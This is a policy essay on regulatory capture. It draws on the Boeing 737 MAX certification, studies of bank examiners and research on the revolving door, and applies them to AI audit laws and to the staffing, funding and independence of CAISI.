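Investigators disagreed about how much to blame delegation. A House committee concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had concealed information and that the FAA's oversight was grossly insufficient. It also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did checks for the FAA reported undue pressure. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary had found in January 2020 that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, and it recommended keeping delegation.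 In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA's training group. A jury later acquitted the Boeing pilot whom prosecutors accused of misleading that group.

Since Congress changed the law in December 2020, the FAA must approve the individual Boeing employees who do checks on its behalf and give them FAA advisers. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including major changes to systems like MCAS, and face penalties for interfering with employees who act for the FAA. The agency must also review the key assumptions about a new critical system before delegating work on it.

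These changes have only partly worked. An expert panel that the law created reported in 2024 that Boeing had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions.

### Was it capture?

The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX meets parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture. The public needed an independent check of a system that could crash a plane, and the FAA gave most of that work to the manufacturer, Boeing. Boeing also lobbied for a 2018 law that made it harder for the FAA to take delegated work back. But the FAA had certified the MAX in 2017, so that law cannot explain the mistake in certifying it.

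An agency that cannot get the money to do all the work will delegate even if nobody has captured it. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do everything itself. The training group also based its decision on false information, and an honest, tough official might have done the same.

Ignorance less easily explains what the FAA did after the first crash, because the agency had its own estimate of 15 more crashes. This suggests that we can distinguish capture from a lack of expertise by looking at what officials do once they have the facts. If better information makes them stricter, the agency mainly needs more experts, but if they stay lenient, more experts will not help much. Officials may still have honest reasons for leniency, such as the FAA's belief that warned pilots could cope until the software was ready.

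An AI auditor could easily end up in the same position as the FAA's training group. A developer might describe a model accurately in January and give it new tools in March, and the auditor would learn of the change only if someone mentioned it. Those testing the model may know about the change when those judging its safeguards do not. Audit laws should therefore require developers to report such changes to everyone who relied on the earlier description.

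### Two examiners for the same bank

Bank examinations provide unusually good evidence on why one regulator is stricter than another. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) studied American banks that state and federal examiners took turns inspecting between 1996 and 2010. Both sets of examiners applied the same rules and rated each bank from 1 (best) to 5. They usually switched every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule that did not depend on the bank's health, so a consistent difference in ratings must have come from the examiners.

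Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed those downgrades by upgrading more often. The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed. A bank with a gap one standard deviation larger than average was about 40% more likely to end up in severe distress. Federal examiners did not seem too harsh, because banks made just as many new loans under them. Agarwal and colleagues describe the harm more cautiously in their 2014 version than in the 2013 draft, claiming only that inconsistent supervision "may" make regulation less effective.

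Agarwal and colleagues then tested several reasons for the states' leniency.

| Change of one standard deviation | Effect on state leniency, relative to federal examiners |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | About 50% more |
| Larger bank | About 30% more |
| More examiners who later found jobs in finance | About 25% less |
| More of the budget spent on training | About 10% less |

The biggest factor was the local economy, which suggests that state examiners went easy on banks to protect jobs. That can be a harmful mistake, but it is capture only if the banks brought it about. AI regulators could make the same mistake without any lobbying. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies may hesitate to enforce its audit law during a downturn, and federal officials may go easy on a developer because they fear falling behind China.

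Better-trained examiners were stricter, which supports hiring and training experts. Measures of state corruption explained little of the variation in strictness. Agarwal and colleagues also found no sign that the prospect of a banking job made examiners lenient. States whose examiners more often got such jobs were stricter, which the researchers took as a sign that those examiners were more capable. But they used the rate at which examiners got banking jobs to measure both skill and the temptation to be lenient, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

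### Does the revolving door make officials lenient?

Officials who hope to work in the industry could go easy on future employers or be tough on them to prove their own ability, and researchers have found both behaviors.

The broadest evidence for leniency comes from a US ethics rule. Federal employees who earn above a threshold, $172,400 in 2021, may not contact their old agency on anyone's behalf for a year after they leave. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined the records of 22 million federal employees and found 33 agencies where unusually many people earned just below the threshold. It estimates that about half of the staff in those agencies responded to the rule, giving up an average of $6,400 a year to avoid the restriction.

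These agencies also issued fewer and less burdensome rules, but agencies differ in so many ways that this comparison is weak evidence by itself. A better test came in 2014, when the restriction first applied to the SEC. SEC lawyers above the threshold then had less to gain from leaving, and they brought more enforcement actions.

According to Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and the extra patents were of lower quality. The effect was weaker in years when firms were hiring fewer examiners.

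Former officials can also be useful to companies. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) found that, among companies the SEC had questioned about their filings, those that used former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of having to amend the filing. The difference came mostly from lawyers who had left the agency recently, which could reflect friendships there or fresh knowledge of what it wants.

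*Revolving Door and SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. The results mostly fit the theory that lawyers enforce the law vigorously to build a reputation, though those based in Washington showed some signs of leniency. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more people moved between banks and bank regulators when enforcement was intense. This suggests that banks were paying for knowledge of the rules rather than rewarding favors.

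*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* reports that share prices rose by an average of 0.6% when financial firms announced that they had hired a former regulator. Investors seem to value these hires, but the rise does not show whether the firms gained influence or expertise.

The results probably differ because strict enforcement helps officials get hired in some jobs but not in others. A lawyer who wins a difficult case shows skill to law firms that might hire them. A patent examiner does little to impress employers by rejecting an application, but can please a possible employer by approving one. An AI tester who finds a dangerous flaw is more like the lawyer, since developers want to hire people who can break models. The official who decides whether the flaw should delay a release is more like the patent examiner, and so needs closer supervision.

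### What experts feared in 2024

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), before any US state had passed an audit law for frontier developers. The experts worried mainly about corrosive capture, in which companies would get weak rules or none. They also worried that companies would persuade officials to focus on some goals and neglect others.

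In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned companies' power to set the agenda. They mentioned lobbying and other advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. Seven experts mentioned officials' respect for the industry's status, which is a form of cultural capture. These interviews record what informed people suspected, and cannot establish how often the companies succeeded.

### Who supports AI audit rules now?

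Some developers now support mandatory audits. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* notes that the company had not supported a federal audit mandate before and was endorsing only parts of the bill. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI also called California's new auditor laws a step in the right direction but said it preferred a federal requirement. Earlier that year it had backed the Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability in exchange for publishing documents.

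Developers are also funding opposite sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that promotes light national rules in place of stricter state ones, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. This division makes it harder for a regulator to please the industry, and it gives each side a reason to expose the other's lobbying.

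Several recent decisions look like capture, but each has an innocent explanation too.

| What happened | Capture explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The White House cut its early access to new models from up to 90 days to up to 30 after lobbying by technology executives | Developers bought themselves a shorter delay | Officials thought 30 days was enough and worried about China |
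| California dropped a standards commission from SB 813 after trade associations opposed the bill | The industry removed the part that would have judged safety | Nobody could yet write good standards, and a commission costs money |
| OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act | The bill would cancel Illinois's audits and burden smaller rivals | One national rule is simpler, and this one would judge adequacy as well as compliance |
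| CAISI has had little money for its tests | Developers benefit from a weak tester | Congress funds many technical agencies poorly |

The White House decision comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, because both the lobbying and the shorter period are on record. However, there is no benchmark for how long testers need to find the worst dangers. The change reduced safety if they need 60 days, but not if they need 20. In California, the timing fits the capture explanation, but nobody has shown that the trade associations' opposition caused legislators to drop the commission.

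OpenAI's motives should become clearer if Congress amends the bill. A company that wanted good audits could accept keeping Illinois's rules in force until the federal ones started, publishing a verifier's final opinion, and fining developers that ignored it, even if it disliked some details, while a company that mainly wanted to escape state audits would resist all three.

### Would audits keep rivals out?

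Rules that protect the public can still help big companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the examples of drug approval and the 2010 bank reforms, whose fixed costs large firms could bear much more easily than small ones.

An audit requirement has the same tendency, but it would probably be a minor obstacle in frontier AI. If an audit costs $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the Illinois threshold, and 0.01% for one with $20 billion. The smaller company bears a larger burden relative to its revenue, but 0.4% is unlikely to stop anyone who can afford to train a frontier model. Illinois exempts companies below the threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would also exempt small developers.

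Unwritten rules could protect the leaders much more effectively. Under the unpublished White House framework, invited developers can learn what officials want while others have to guess. A startup might lose far more from an unexpected month-long delay than from a $2 million audit. The secrecy would give the leading companies the kind of advantage Stigler described, even if officials' only reason for it was security.

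### A small agency with large clients

In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year. The full amount would pay for the computing in 25 investigations like METR's at OpenAI, with nothing left for staff. The roughly $100 million a year implied by the draft House bill would let CAISI do much more.

Some of the companies that CAISI tests have supported it. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organizations, including large AI developers, urged Congress to give the institute a permanent legal basis. A respected government tester can reassure customers and make state laws seem less necessary. Developers may therefore want CAISI to be competent but to have no power to stop a release, as OpenAI proposed in June 2026.

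CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary, so it faces the same pressure as private evaluators that need developers' permission to access a model. As long as its model reviews stay unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether this pressure affects its conclusions.

### What protects a regulator?

Hiring experts is the protection against capture with the best evidence. Better-trained bank examiners were stricter, and the FAA delegated so much partly because it lacked engineers. But the ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, much less than a good AI researcher can earn at a developer. CAISI will also have to hire some people from the companies it tests. Like an IVO's staff, they should wait a few years before assessing a former employer.

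How a regulator is funded also matters, though the evidence is harder to interpret. State bank examiners depend on fees that rise with a bank's size, and they were more lenient toward large banks, but this may also be because large banks employ more people and are harder to understand. Fees can still pay for good staff, as they did at the FDA. They are dangerous when a company can take its fee elsewhere, as a bank can by switching to a federal regulator, or when companies can bargain over the agency's deadlines. Congress could avoid most of this danger by fixing the fee in law and requiring developers to pay it whatever the result.

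Two overseers can catch each other's mistakes, but they seem to work better at the same time than in rotation. Before the 1990s reforms, federal and state examiners often both inspected a bank every year. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks before and after their examiners began taking turns, using similar national banks as a control group, and found that ratings became more lenient after the switch. For AI, this favors letting states keep their own audit rules alongside federal ones. However, Moss and Carpenter warn that splitting a complex subject between agencies can leave each with too few experts, and so more dependent on the industry. States could avoid this by sharing a single testing staff while keeping separate powers to enforce their laws.

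Published criteria and reports make favors to companies easier to spot. Moss and Carpenter describe how rules that require agencies to announce proposals and accept comments let journalists and public interest groups follow agency work that companies can already afford to track. The evidence is mostly case studies, which cannot show how much publicity reduces capture. But New York's comptroller could discover the city's weak enforcement of its hiring law only because employers had to publish their audits.

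Outside groups can use such information only if someone has to listen to them. Courts can overturn a decision that lacks evidence, but only if someone with a legal right to sue brings the case. In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue under the audit law, so one who is friendly with developers could let violations go unchallenged. A legislature could let qualified groups demand a written explanation when officials decline to act on a critical audit, and ask a court to review it. Moss and Carpenter report that consumer representatives tend to be effective when they have a clear purpose and expertise. Some groups will have their own interests. Audit firms, for example, profit from mandates whether or not the audits improve safety.

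Longer cooling-off periods would probably achieve little. In *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their data to model several possible reforms.

| Reform | Change in leniency | Change in people willing to work for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the one-year restriction | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Extend it to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Double the chance that a lenient official is caught and reprimanded | −50% | −4.1% |

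An agency that would otherwise attract 1,000 recruits would lose about one with the longer restriction and 41 with the stricter supervision. The supervision seems worthwhile for most agencies because it halves leniency. But it could hurt CAISI, which has so few qualified candidates that losing even one or two might leave nobody who understood a particular danger. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that restrictions should depend on the agency and the job an official moves to. For AI, that could mean letting a tester leave to build safeguards for a developer, while barring a licensing official from representing that developer before the agency.

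Rotating examiners can stop them from growing too close to one company, but an examiner who is new to a developer will depend more on its explanations. Assignments of about three years would be a reasonable compromise, as with auditors. The agency could also have a colleague from another team review the examiners' most important decisions. The colleague would not need to know every detail of the model to ask why a failed test had not delayed its release.
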